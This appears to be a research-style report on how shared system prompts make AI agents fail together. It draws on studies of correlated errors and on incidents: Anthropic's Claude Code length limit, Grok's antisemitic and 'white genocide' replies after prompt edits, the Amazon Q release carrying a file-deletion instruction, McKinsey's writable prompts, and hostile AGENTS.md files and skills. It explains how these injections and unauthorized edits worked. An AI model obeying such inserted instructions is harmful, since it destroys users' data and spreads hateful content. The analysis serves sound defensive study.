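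*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on AI. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers used three prompting strategies: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, as a company would, and took votes among sets of three or five of the remaining programs.

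Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to roughly 0.95, so it captured 44% of that gain. The researchers then compared sets whose programs shared a characteristic against sets whose programs differed in it.

| What the five programs shared or mixed | Share of possible gain when shared | Share when mixed |
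|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models almost doubled the benefit of voting, while mixing prompting strategies hardly changed it. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, failures coincided even more, and the choice of model also mattered more. Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same underlying mistake.

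These results don't quite describe a company that runs one model under 30 prompts. Programs that shared a prompting strategy could still come from several models, so the comparison shows what different prompts add to a mixture of models. They might add more or less with a single model. The study also left out the largest models, and contest problems are worded more precisely than most office work.

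Other experiments show that errors often remain correlated when the model changes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs written by different coding agents. Among pairs with a calculable correlation, 34 of 52 from the same agent failed on exactly the same tests, as did 87 of 158 from different agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

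Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the models' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and all the employers used the same job description, so the models' shared errors explain only part of the gap. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) had proposed that decision-makers who share components tend to fail the same people. A shared prompt is one such component, but the simulation did not vary it.

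Hossain and colleagues varied the prompt by using each of five models with two prompt styles, which gave them ten judges. One style asked for a direct comparison of two answers, and the other for a rating of each answer first. Judges that shared a style were no more correlated than judges that didn't (a difference of 0.000, plus or minus 0.014). The effect of sharing a model was less clear. On one dataset, the same model under the two styles made less similar errors than two different models did, and on another it made more similar ones. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56, well above the average for the ten weaker judges, so a company that buys from three vendors may get much less independence than it expects.

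### Experiments in which different prompts helped

Different prompts made a clear difference in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, by Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in which models judged proofs of olympiad problems. The best method called the same model 12 times with eight different prompts. A general grading prompt ran five times, and seven specialized prompts ran once each. One of these had the model check the conditions of every theorem, and another had it act as a skeptic. A proof passed if at least eight of the 12 calls accepted it.

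For both models in this comparison, the method was more accurate than running the best single prompt 12 times, and its verdicts changed less between runs. With 12 copies of one prompt, the number of votes for a doubtful proof stayed near the threshold, so the verdict could flip from one run to the next. Merging the prompts into one long prompt and running it once did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

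Each prompt missed errors that others caught. At an earlier stage, Naik and colleagues collected 12 prompts for finding errors and tested them with one model on 140 faulty proofs. The strictest prompt found 108 of the errors, and the 12 together found all but three. The model could recognize almost every error, but no single prompt led it to look for all of them.

Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, compared two ways of adding variety to majority voting on yes-or-no questions. In one, a single model answered three interpretations of a question. In the other, three models answered the same interpretation. Relative to the best member of each group, voting across interpretations did better than voting across models.

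This result is weaker than it sounds. With the GPT models, the vote across models beat two of the three models' own votes across interpretations on every dataset, and lost only to the best model's. Asking GPT-4 the original question once did better than any of these votes on two of the three datasets. The group also mixed strong and weak models, so the weak ones could outvote the strong one. All the models are old, and the experiment doesn't show whether current ones would benefit.

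The results probably differ mostly because the prompts changed different things. In the programming experiment, the prompts changed how the model approached a problem, but the problem was still precise and had one correct solution. Many programs failed because they were too slow for large inputs or used too much memory, and asking the model to think unconventionally is unlikely to fix that. The proof-checking prompts changed what the model looked for. Rosales and Miret's prompts changed what the question meant, which was possible because some questions were ambiguous (a third of a sample from one dataset, in their judgment).

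Naik and colleagues had Claude Code refine their prompts and voting rule over 30 rounds on proofs with known grades, then picked the combination that did best on another 400 examples. The prompts covered each other's weaknesses because the search selected for this. Thirty teams writing prompts independently have no such process, and several may well forget the same thing, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

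### What remains untested about standing rules

All of these experiments vary the prompt for a particular task. No published experiment appears to have measured whether teams that share standing rules, such as a required tone or a ban on naming customers, fail together more often than teams that write their own.

*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models misuse what they remember about a user, repeated 50 of its cases with system prompts modeled on those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The choice of prompt made no systematic difference, and in one category three models had exactly the same score with all three prompts. This suggests that some failures come from the model and persist when the system prompt changes. But the researchers had removed instructions unrelated to the test from the prompts, and they compared only average scores, which can be the same even when different cases fail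 under each prompt.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a way to predict which of 38 models would share wrong answers. Majority votes among groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers. But they treat a model and its prompting settings as one unit, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that agents with the same model and prompt often share errors, but it also combines the two effects, representing them with a single correlation.

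Studies of agents within one system usually focus on the model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a three-agent triage system whose agents made errors together about 3.5 times as often as independence would predict, and treats it as established that agents sharing a model may fail together. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organizations, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that even different models can fail together when they rely on the same corrupted search index or the same tools. The argument extends to a shared prompt, which every model also reads.

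The proof-checking study by Naik and colleagues provides some evidence for this. One of its three standard grading prompts demanded a strict step-by-step check, and it led models from different companies to make the same mistake of rejecting correct proofs. Accuracy fell the most for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, by 27.3%. The study compared grading prompts and did not examine organizations, but a company that used that prompt for all its reviewers would have had a common cause of failure that mixing models could not remove.

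How much a shared rule correlates teams' failures probably depends on what the rule changes. "Always respond in formal English" affects the manner of an answer and is unlikely to make 30 teams give wrong prices in the same week. "Reject any refund request with incomplete paperwork" changes the decision itself, and if the rule is wrong, every team that handles refunds will reject the same kind of customer. The teams' models also matter, because a bad rule may affect only the teams whose model responds to it in a certain way, just as Dhuri's rules file hurt Codex but hardly affected the other agents.

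How widely a failure spreads also depends on whether the fault is in the prompt's text or in how well the model follows it. When a model occasionally ignores a good rule, as the models in Eliav's tests did, the lapses occur in individual answers. They may cluster around hard cases, but they need not affect every team at once. More reliable instruction-following reduces these lapses, but it also makes an error in the text more likely to affect everyone. The edit behind Anthropic's regression in April 2026 was an error in the text, as are the bad configuration files behind some outages in conventional software.

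A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give the same tasks to one model under a shared prompt and under 30 prompts that different teams had written for the same purpose, record which tasks failed, and calculate r in each case. Repeating this with several models would show how much the prompt and the model each contribute to r. The test would detect everyday failures but miss a rare bad edit unless the researchers introduced one deliberately.

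## Mistaken edits that reached every user

AI vendors have already run part of this test by accident. Anthropic and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, have each published an account of a prompt change that went wrong, including when it took effect and how they traced it. Both vendors had changed their own instructions, which reach many more people than any one company's prompt.

### A limit on length

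In spring 2026, Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for a new model, Opus 4.7, which wrote much more than Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the extra text made the model better at hard problems. Anthropic tried to shorten the output through training, product changes and the system prompt. A new line in the prompt told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a test, and to keep final responses within 100 words unless the task required more detail.

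Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no regression and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. The line was meant to correct a habit of Opus 4.7, but Claude Code also used it with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

By then, Anthropic had been investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality for more than a month. As part of that work, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure what each one did, a method called ablation, and used a broader set of evaluations than they had before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

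Anthropic does not explain how a length limit made the code worse, but its remark about hard problems suggests that an agent has less of its own reasoning to build on when it can write only 25 words between actions.

### Complaints that began before the edit

The complaints began in early March, before the new line was added, so it cannot have caused most of them. Anthropic traced those to two changes in the software around the model.

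| Change | In effect in 2026 | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users returning to a session after an hour or more |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Users whose product loaded that prompt |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it answers, because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. It raised the default again when users objected. The bug came from a change meant to make resuming old sessions cheaper. The software should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach.

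The effort setting and the bug overlapped for about 12 days, but Anthropic had corrected both before it added the length limit to the prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) nevertheless calls all three changes overlapping. User complaints did continue, and those about the length limit in mid-April would have sounded much like those about the bug in March.

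People also had very different experiences of the same product. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recent ones. The bug would have affected him constantly, while a programmer who started a new session for each task would never have encountered it. InfoQ also describes a user's audit of 6,852 session files. The user, Stella Laurenzo, found that Claude was doing less research before it edited code. This is consistent with Anthropic's account but doesn't identify a single cause.

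Anthropic had trouble reproducing the problems. Some of its staff used test versions of Claude Code rather than the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. At first, the company could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

The length limit was also harder to identify as a cause because it arrived on April 16, the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Anyone who switched models that day and noticed a difference would naturally have attributed it to the new model.

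The earlier faults may also have helped Anthropic find this one. Its engineers were testing the prompt line by line because of complaints that those faults had mostly caused. If the length limit had been the only fault, they might have had no reason to run those tests.

### Why a small loss escapes notice

Suppose a programmer gives Claude Code ten tasks a day and it normally completes 80% of them. Over four days, the programmer would expect eight failures. If a bad line in the system prompt lowers the success rate to 77%, that rises to 9.2. Chance alone commonly moves the total by two or three, so the programmer could not notice the difference from their own work.

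A company with 300 such programmers would expect 2,760 failures instead of 2,400, far more than chance would produce. But it would notice the increase only if it recorded the outcome of every task and the work had not become harder. A line like Anthropic's raises everyone's failure rate slightly, and each team mistakes its share of the extra failures for bad luck. In the earlier example of 30 teams, by contrast, a common cause made every team fail in the same week.

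An evaluation suite, a fixed set of test tasks run before and after a change, can pool results in this way, but its scores also vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents built on three models on the same 500 programming tasks, ten times per configuration. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing had changed between runs.

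Tiny differences in wording at the start of a task can produce these gaps. In one case, two runs of the same model were identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments). Then one run produced a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other a plan to check the source code more generally. They searched in different places, and only the second run fixed the problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a team needs about nine runs of each version to detect a 2-point change reliably, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point change. By the same formula, detecting a 3-point drop takes about four runs of each. If a team ran each prompt only once, a 3-point drop would produce a statistically significant result about 29% of the time, and the worse prompt would score higher about 8% of the time. These figures assume the typical variation in the study, and Anthropic's models may vary more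 or less.

Anthropic probably missed the fault mainly because its original tests measured the wrong things, not because of noise, since the drop appeared on one evaluation in the broader set. Anthropic has written elsewhere that its first evaluations for Claude Code covered narrow areas such as concision and file edits, and that it later added evaluations of more complex behaviors. A length limit would score as an improvement on a test of concision. Anthropic does not list the evaluations it ran before April 16, but any edit carries this risk because people test first for the improvement they want.

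Checking every line also takes a lot of computation. For a 100-line prompt, running 500 tasks four times without each line would take 200,000 attempts, plus runs of the full prompt. At the usual significance threshold, about five harmless lines would still appear to matter by chance. Removing one line at a time can also miss faults. If two lines both demand short answers, removing either may change little because the other still applies.

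### Customers who supplied their own prompts

The three changes affected Claude Code, Anthropic's Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (its agent for general office work), but not the API, Anthropic's programming interface. A bank running Opus 4.6 through the API with its own prompt had the same model as Claude Code's users but never received the length limit.

This comparison is good evidence that the models had not deteriorated. Willison drew the same conclusion and attributed all three faults to the harness. But the comparison is weak evidence about the length limit in particular, because API customers did not get the other two changes either, and they do different work from Claude Code's users. Anthropic's statement that its API and the systems that run the models were unaffected also describes the service, not how well customers' agents performed.

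The ablation is much better evidence about the line itself, since the engineers could hold the model and the tasks constant. But Anthropic does not say how many runs it made, or whether "3%" means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score. When a company runs many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, although the same drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic also says the line was harmful "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same words might be harmless in a different prompt.

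The case also does not show that writing one's own prompt is safer. The bank could have added a word limit to its own prompt, and it would have had fewer users to complain and probably fewer tests to reveal the damage. Its separate prompt protected it from Anthropic's mistake and would have confined any mistake of its own to the bank's users.

The Agent SDK falls between the two arrangements. According to Anthropic's current documentation, developers get a minimal prompt unless they choose Claude Code's or write their own. If the SDK worked that way in April, two companies could have used it with the same model, and only the one that chose Claude Code's prompt would have received the length limit.

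A company that had carefully tested its own CLAUDE.md file would still have been exposed, because Claude Code combines that file with Anthropic's prompt. An administrator looking for the cause would have found no recent edit to the company's text. InfoQ quotes one user asking Anthropic to "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed".

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained after April 20, and treats the success of that user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This support is weak because the workaround targeted five habits at once, and the user quotes the phrase "short and concise", which does not appear in the line Anthropic removed. Anthropic has since cut the prompt by 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*.

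### Retired instructions return to Grok

Grok replies to people who mention its account in posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some of this was unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), which quotes xAI's explanation.

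xAI traced the behavior to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update did not touch the model. It changed code that runs before the model receives a post, and as an unintended result, that code added a block of 11 retired instructions to the prompt. Most were unremarkable, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links.

xAI experimented with the block, including by removing parts of it, and narrowed the cause to three instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The bot was to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to follow the earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones. An instruction to match someone's tone is harmless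 in most conversations, but following it in reply to an extremist post means writing more extremist content.

xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and switched off the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the block, rebuilt the surrounding code and tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had set it off. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected, which is the same kind of comparison as Anthropic's API, and has the same limits.

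xAI's first public response had pointed to the model. While the posts were still spreading, Grok's account wrote of banning hate speech before Grok posts, and of users helping xAI to "quickly identify and update the model", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Three days later, the company said the model was not at fault.

xAI had also changed Grok's prompt on purpose just before the incident. Fortune (2025) reported new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that Grok could substantiate. PolitiFact dates that edit to the July 4 weekend, and Fortune's source to Monday, July 7. xAI's explanation blames only the retired block. It may be right, since the company could test each text separately, but it published no results from those tests. The two sets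 of instructions pushed in a similar direction and arrived within days of each other, so outsiders cannot tell whether the deliberate edit contributed.

Deleting the instructions did not undo all their effects. Grok 4, a new model that xAI released that week, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" posts, by then a popular joke. Willison (2025) records that xAI edited the prompt again on July 15 to address this. One new line required Grok to answer from its own analysis rather than from what earlier versions had said.

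### How the two failures compare

| | Claude Code, April 2026 | Grok on X, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | One deliberate line | Eleven old instructions, added by accident |
| Time to detection | Up to 4 days | At most 13 hours |
| Time until it stopped | 4 days | 16 hours |
| How the vendor found it | Evaluation during an existing investigation | Offensive posts in public |
| Known harm | 3% drop on one evaluation | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler |

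The size of an edit does not reliably predict the damage. Grok's block was longer, but xAI blamed only three of its lines, and each might pass a quick review. Severity better explains how quickly each failure was detected. Anyone could recognize Grok's posts as a failure, while Anthropic needed a suitable evaluation to detect a problem. Grok's failure was detected faster but was no less harmful. Maginative reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, and that its remarks about Polish politicians became a matter for the European Commission.

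Testing before release missed these mistakes for different reasons. Anthropic tested the text that it later released, but its evaluations did not measure the damage the text caused. A better evaluation suite could have caught the problem. xAI says it normally tests Grok's system prompt against many kinds of users, but the prompt that ran on July 8 contained a block that nobody had meant to include. To catch it, someone would have had to test or inspect the final text that the software assembled.

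Some mistaken edits can be found just by reading the prompt. In February 2025, Grok briefly had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users on X pointed it out, and xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had added it without asking anyone, believing it would help (Fortune, 2025). The lack of approval makes this case similar to the unauthorized edit that xAI reported that May. Outsiders could see the fault from the wording alone, but a problem with a 25-word limit is harder to spot this way because the instruction looks sensible.

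All of these cases were discovered because someone noticed bad behavior or a suspicious sentence, or was already looking for a fault. Edits that reduce performance by a few percent and draw no complaints rarely leave a public record, so the documented failures are probably more dramatic and shorter than most. A company that writes its own shared prompt is more likely to make a mistake like Anthropic's than one like Grok's, and it will usually have fewer users and fewer tests to help find it.

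## Unauthorized instructions inserted into a shared prompt

Anthropic's length limit and xAI's July update were mistakes by people authorized to change the product. An outsider, or an employee acting without approval, can also insert an instruction into the shared prompt and so reach every team's AI.

One way to insert an unauthorized instruction is to alter the shared prompt at its source. Every team that loads the prompt, however careful, then receives the instruction, and the model treats it like the legitimate ones.

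An attacker can also leave the shared prompt untouched and mislead agents with a hostile document, such as a web page or a product manual. This is the more familiar form of prompt injection. Only teams whose agents open the document are at risk. But if those agents share a prompt, a model and software, a document that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others.

### The Amazon Q release

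Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon keeps the extension's code in a public repository, where anyone can propose a change but only authorized accounts can make one. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the system that builds the extension held an access token with excessive permissions. An outsider used the token to commit malicious code to the repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. The code contained an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

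A syntax error stopped the instruction from reaching the assistant. AWS states that the code did not execute successfully, whereas *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) mentions reports that it ran without doing harm. Both accounts are consistent with *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (NVD, 2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, which says that the code ran whenever the extension started, but the error made its call to the AI tool fail.

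The intruder claimed to have broken the code on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. Either way, a syntax error could stop this instruction only because it was part of a program. An instruction typed into a text box for organization instructions doesn't have to run as code, and a model would probably understand it even with a spelling mistake.

AWS concluded from the code that no customer resources were affected. The cloud specialist Corey Quinn, quoted in The Stack, objected that the company could not see its customers' machines and so could not know that nothing had happened. That would be a fair objection to a claim based on observing customers, but a syntax error that blocks the call on one machine should block it on all of them. It is harder to rule out that the intruder changed something else. In a separate bulletin, AWS (2025) disclosed that the intruder had also gained access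 to a second product's repository.

### When Amazon withdrew the bad version

Press reports differ on how long version 1.84.0 was available. Toulas and *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) both date its replacement, version 1.85.0, to July 24. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* gives a much earlier date, based on timestamps in GitHub's public records.

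| Time (UTC), July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 13, 20:30 | Outsider finishes adding the malicious code |
| July 17, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| July 18, 23:21 | A correction removes the malicious code |
| July 19, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| July 23, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes the story |
| July 24, 01:00 | AWS publishes its bulletin |

The timestamps are better evidence than the news reports, and they show that version 1.84.0 was the latest version for about 31 hours, not a week. Reporters probably assumed that Amazon released the replacement after disclosing the problem, because the bulletin describes both without dating the release.

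The earlier date makes Amazon's repair look faster and its disclosure slower. Someone had removed the code by July 18, but users got no public warning until July 23, more than four days after the replacement came out.

Accounts also differ on when the intruder first approached the repository. The intruder said they proposed a change in late June, while SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives the date as July 13. Zenity Labs found no June activity in the repository from the account that made the malicious edits. The intruder could have used another account, but the public records support only the July date.

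### Why 964,000 installations is not the exposure

Only machines that installed or updated to version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension received the malicious code, and that version was the latest for little more than a day. AWS's bulletin does not give the number of machines affected. Johnivan mentions speculation that the instruction could have put a million developers at risk. SC Media reported more than 964,000 installations, but that figure covers the whole period since Amazon first listed the extension, and it can include people who removed it long ago or installed it more than once.

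The gap between installations and exposure can be even wider. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes another Visual Studio Code extension that had about 2.2 million installations, but its malicious version was available for only roughly 18 minutes. The incident still led to the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. A few exposed machines can be enough for a serious breach if one of them belongs to someone with valuable access.

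### An edit from inside xAI

An employee may be able to change a shared prompt without stealing a token. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorized and said it directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa even when people had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

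xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit got around it. The company reversed the change, began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised new checks to stop employees from editing them without review. It did not name the person responsible.

This account comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming one person rather than the company. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for the February edit. But even if a manager had approved the May edit, the incident would still show that one change by an insider could alter Grok's replies across X.

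The edit was easy to notice because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. An instruction that slanted answers only when someone asked about the country would have produced far fewer odd replies, and each might have looked like an ordinary model error.

### McKinsey's prompts in a writable database

A company's own shared prompts can have the same weakness as those of vendors like Amazon and xAI. In February 2026, the security firm CodeWall tested Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the security firm's AI agent gained read and write access to Lilli's main database within two hours. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten them to change the advice consultants received, without releasing any new software.

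CodeWall says an attacker could have done this, but it does not report changing any prompts. It alerted McKinsey on March 1, and McKinsey closed the openings the next day.

CodeWall sells security testing, so it benefits from making the danger sound large. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that CodeWall did not publish enough detail for outsiders to confirm every number or step. McKinsey said an outside investigation found no evidence of unauthorized access to client data. D'Angelo still considers the broad account credible. He thinks the way in was an ordinary software flaw, and that storing the prompts in the same database made its possible consequences much wider.

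Some retellings go further than the evidence. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* refers to 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall reported 95 configurations of prompts and models and did not say that each contained a separate prompt. CodeWall also claims that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs, but that depends on the company, since a database can record who changed an entry and when.

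If someone had changed Lilli's prompts, the company might have taken longer to notice than xAI did. Grok posts in public, where people complain about odd answers within hours. A consultant who received slightly worse advice from Lilli would have had little reason to suspect the prompt.

### One document that misleads many agents

A malicious document can do similar damage without access to the company's prompt. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), such a file could also mislead Amazon Q if the agent opened it during a chat, and the agent could run some commands without confirmation.

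In October 2026, the security firm Forever Security reported a hostile AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained an instruction for the coding agent to install malicious software. The firm's monitoring blocked the installation, and its researchers could not determine how the file had got there. In their tests, Codex followed the attacker's instruction in more than 90% of attempts, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026).

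A rate that high means other teams using the same agent would probably be misled too. Suppose one hostile document in ten can mislead a particular combination of model, prompt and software, and does so 90% of the time, while the other nine always fail. A team that opens a hostile document at random then has a 9% chance of being misled. But if the document has already misled one team, a second team with the same combination has a 90% chance of being misled by it. By the formula for correlated failures used earlier, r is about 0.89.

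An attacker can also raise the odds of success by buying the same commercial product, testing documents on it, and sending a company only the ones that work. The attacker usually can't test them against the company's own shared prompt, so keeping that prompt private may offer some protection.

Giving each team its own prompt would help if a document that misled one agent didn't mislead the others. Forever's result doesn't show whether this happens, because it concerns one file and one product. If the model matters most, as it did in the programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, 30 different prompts would add little protection.

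Not every team will open the same document, so the damage is more limited than from a change at the source, but companies do share reference material. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes a weakness in Context7, a service that supplies coding assistants with up-to-date documentation. The service let the maintainers of a software library attach instructions for AI tools, and researchers found that an attacker could use this feature to send malicious instructions. Teams with different system prompts could have received the same malicious instruction because they used the same documentation.

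Instruction files in shared repositories carry a similar risk. In June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories after a self-spreading program planted malicious code in them to target coding agents, according to *The Miasma Worm Targets Codex CLI* (2026).

### How many sessions one insertion reaches

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff who each start ten AI sessions, spread evenly over an eight-hour day. Together they start 2,500 sessions an hour. Someone inserts an instruction into the shared prompt, and an administrator deletes it 90 minutes later. The deletion takes another hour to reach everyone, the longest delay Anthropic gives for organization instructions. The number of sessions that start with the bad instruction is

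2,500 × (1.5 + 1) = 6,250

Each employee starts about three sessions in that time, so nearly everyone in the company is exposed.

This estimate assumes that the insertion reaches everyone immediately but the deletion reaches nobody until the hour is over. If both spread at the same speed, each employee has the bad instruction for 90 minutes, and the total falls to 3,750.

Sessions already open could add to the number affected. Claude's chat apps resend the organization's text with every message, so a conversation that began before the insertion can still receive the inserted instructions. A Claude Code session that starts while those instructions are in place may keep them after the administrator corrects the file.

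Slow detection can expose more sessions to an unauthorized instruction than slow withdrawal can. If nobody notices the instruction for a full working day, it reaches all 20,000 of that day's sessions, even if the administrator can then withdraw it instantly. xAI took up to 13 hours to notice Grok's behavior in July 2025, although the posts were public and extreme.

Most exposed sessions may be unharmed. If the inserted instruction concerns refunds and 2% of sessions deal with refunds, it applies in about 125 of the 6,250 sessions, and the model may refuse or ignore it in some of those. An instruction to leak whatever the user is working on would apply in far more sessions.

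### One source or thirty copies

A company might respond by giving each of 30 teams its own copy of the prompt. An attacker who altered one copy would then reach about 67 people, who start roughly 208 sessions in two and a half hours. But the company would have 30 copies to protect. If each copy were as likely to be altered as the single shared text, and the company corrected it as quickly, the average number of exposed sessions would be the same. Sharing one text therefore reduces average exposure if the company guards it better than a typical team would guard its own copy, although a successful attack would still reach everyone at once.

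Separate copies may also stay altered for longer than a shared prompt. A team of 67 people starts about 667 sessions a day, so a bad instruction that goes unnoticed in one team's copy reaches 6,250 sessions in a little over nine working days. A central owner who checks the shared text every morning would catch a change far sooner, but few companies would check 30 copies that often.

The Amazon Q incident gives mixed support to the idea that a single source is easier to guard. Amazon has far more security staff than most companies, yet an attacker needed only one token with excessive permissions to get malicious code into a release. Researchers later found a related weakness in the systems that build AWS software. AWS (2026) reports that it then checked all its other open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the weakness. Central management makes such a check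 easier, but attackers also have more reason to spend time on a source that reaches everyone.

Amazon replaced the malicious version, 1.84.0, at its single source in about 31 hours, but it could not correct the copies already on customers' machines. Those copies kept the malicious code until users updated or removed them. AWS also told customers to update any products they had derived from that version.

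Skills, which are reusable sets of instructions that teach an agent a task, had the same problem in 2026. In one campaign, attackers published harmless imitations of real skills on a public registry, waited for people to install them, and then added instructions to steal passwords and other credentials. Vercel, which operates the registry, and Microsoft removed the skills that researchers had identified, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that people who had already installed one still had to delete it themselves. The registry showed more than 1.7 million installations for one family of these skills, though Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* notes that this figure does not count unique users.

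Copies can outlast their source by months. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) covers a different set of malicious skills that an attacker had been publishing since July. By late November the attacker's original account was gone, but researchers still found the malicious files in 487 public repositories, 413 of which were forks (copies of other repositories).

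A shared prompt is therefore easy to correct only if the software keeps fetching it from the source, as happens with Claude's organization instructions. If the IT department instead installs a CLAUDE.md file on each laptop, it has to replace the file on every machine, including any that are switched off that day. And if employees can keep personal versions, as GitLab allows, someone who copied the prompt while it contained the bad sentence will go on using it until they find the sentence themselves.

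## What happens to a shared prompt when the model changes

A shared prompt can also start to fail when the vendor changes the model, even if nobody has edited the prompt. Model drift is a change in behavior caused by a change to the model rather than to the prompt.

### Why the same words produce different behavior

Each new model learns from different training examples, so it may treat the same sentence differently.

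A new model may interpret a shared prompt more literally than the old one. gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's advice, gives the example of a code-review prompt that contains both "find all issues" and "only report high-severity issues". Opus 4.7 follows the wording more closely than Opus 4.6, especially at low effort settings, so it may report fewer of the real problems. A team might take the shorter reports as a sign that its code had improved.

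Other lines exist only to correct an earlier model's bad habit. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, and an old instruction to double-check makes it check too much. Anthropic's length limit was also meant to correct one model's habit, but it made two models' work worse.

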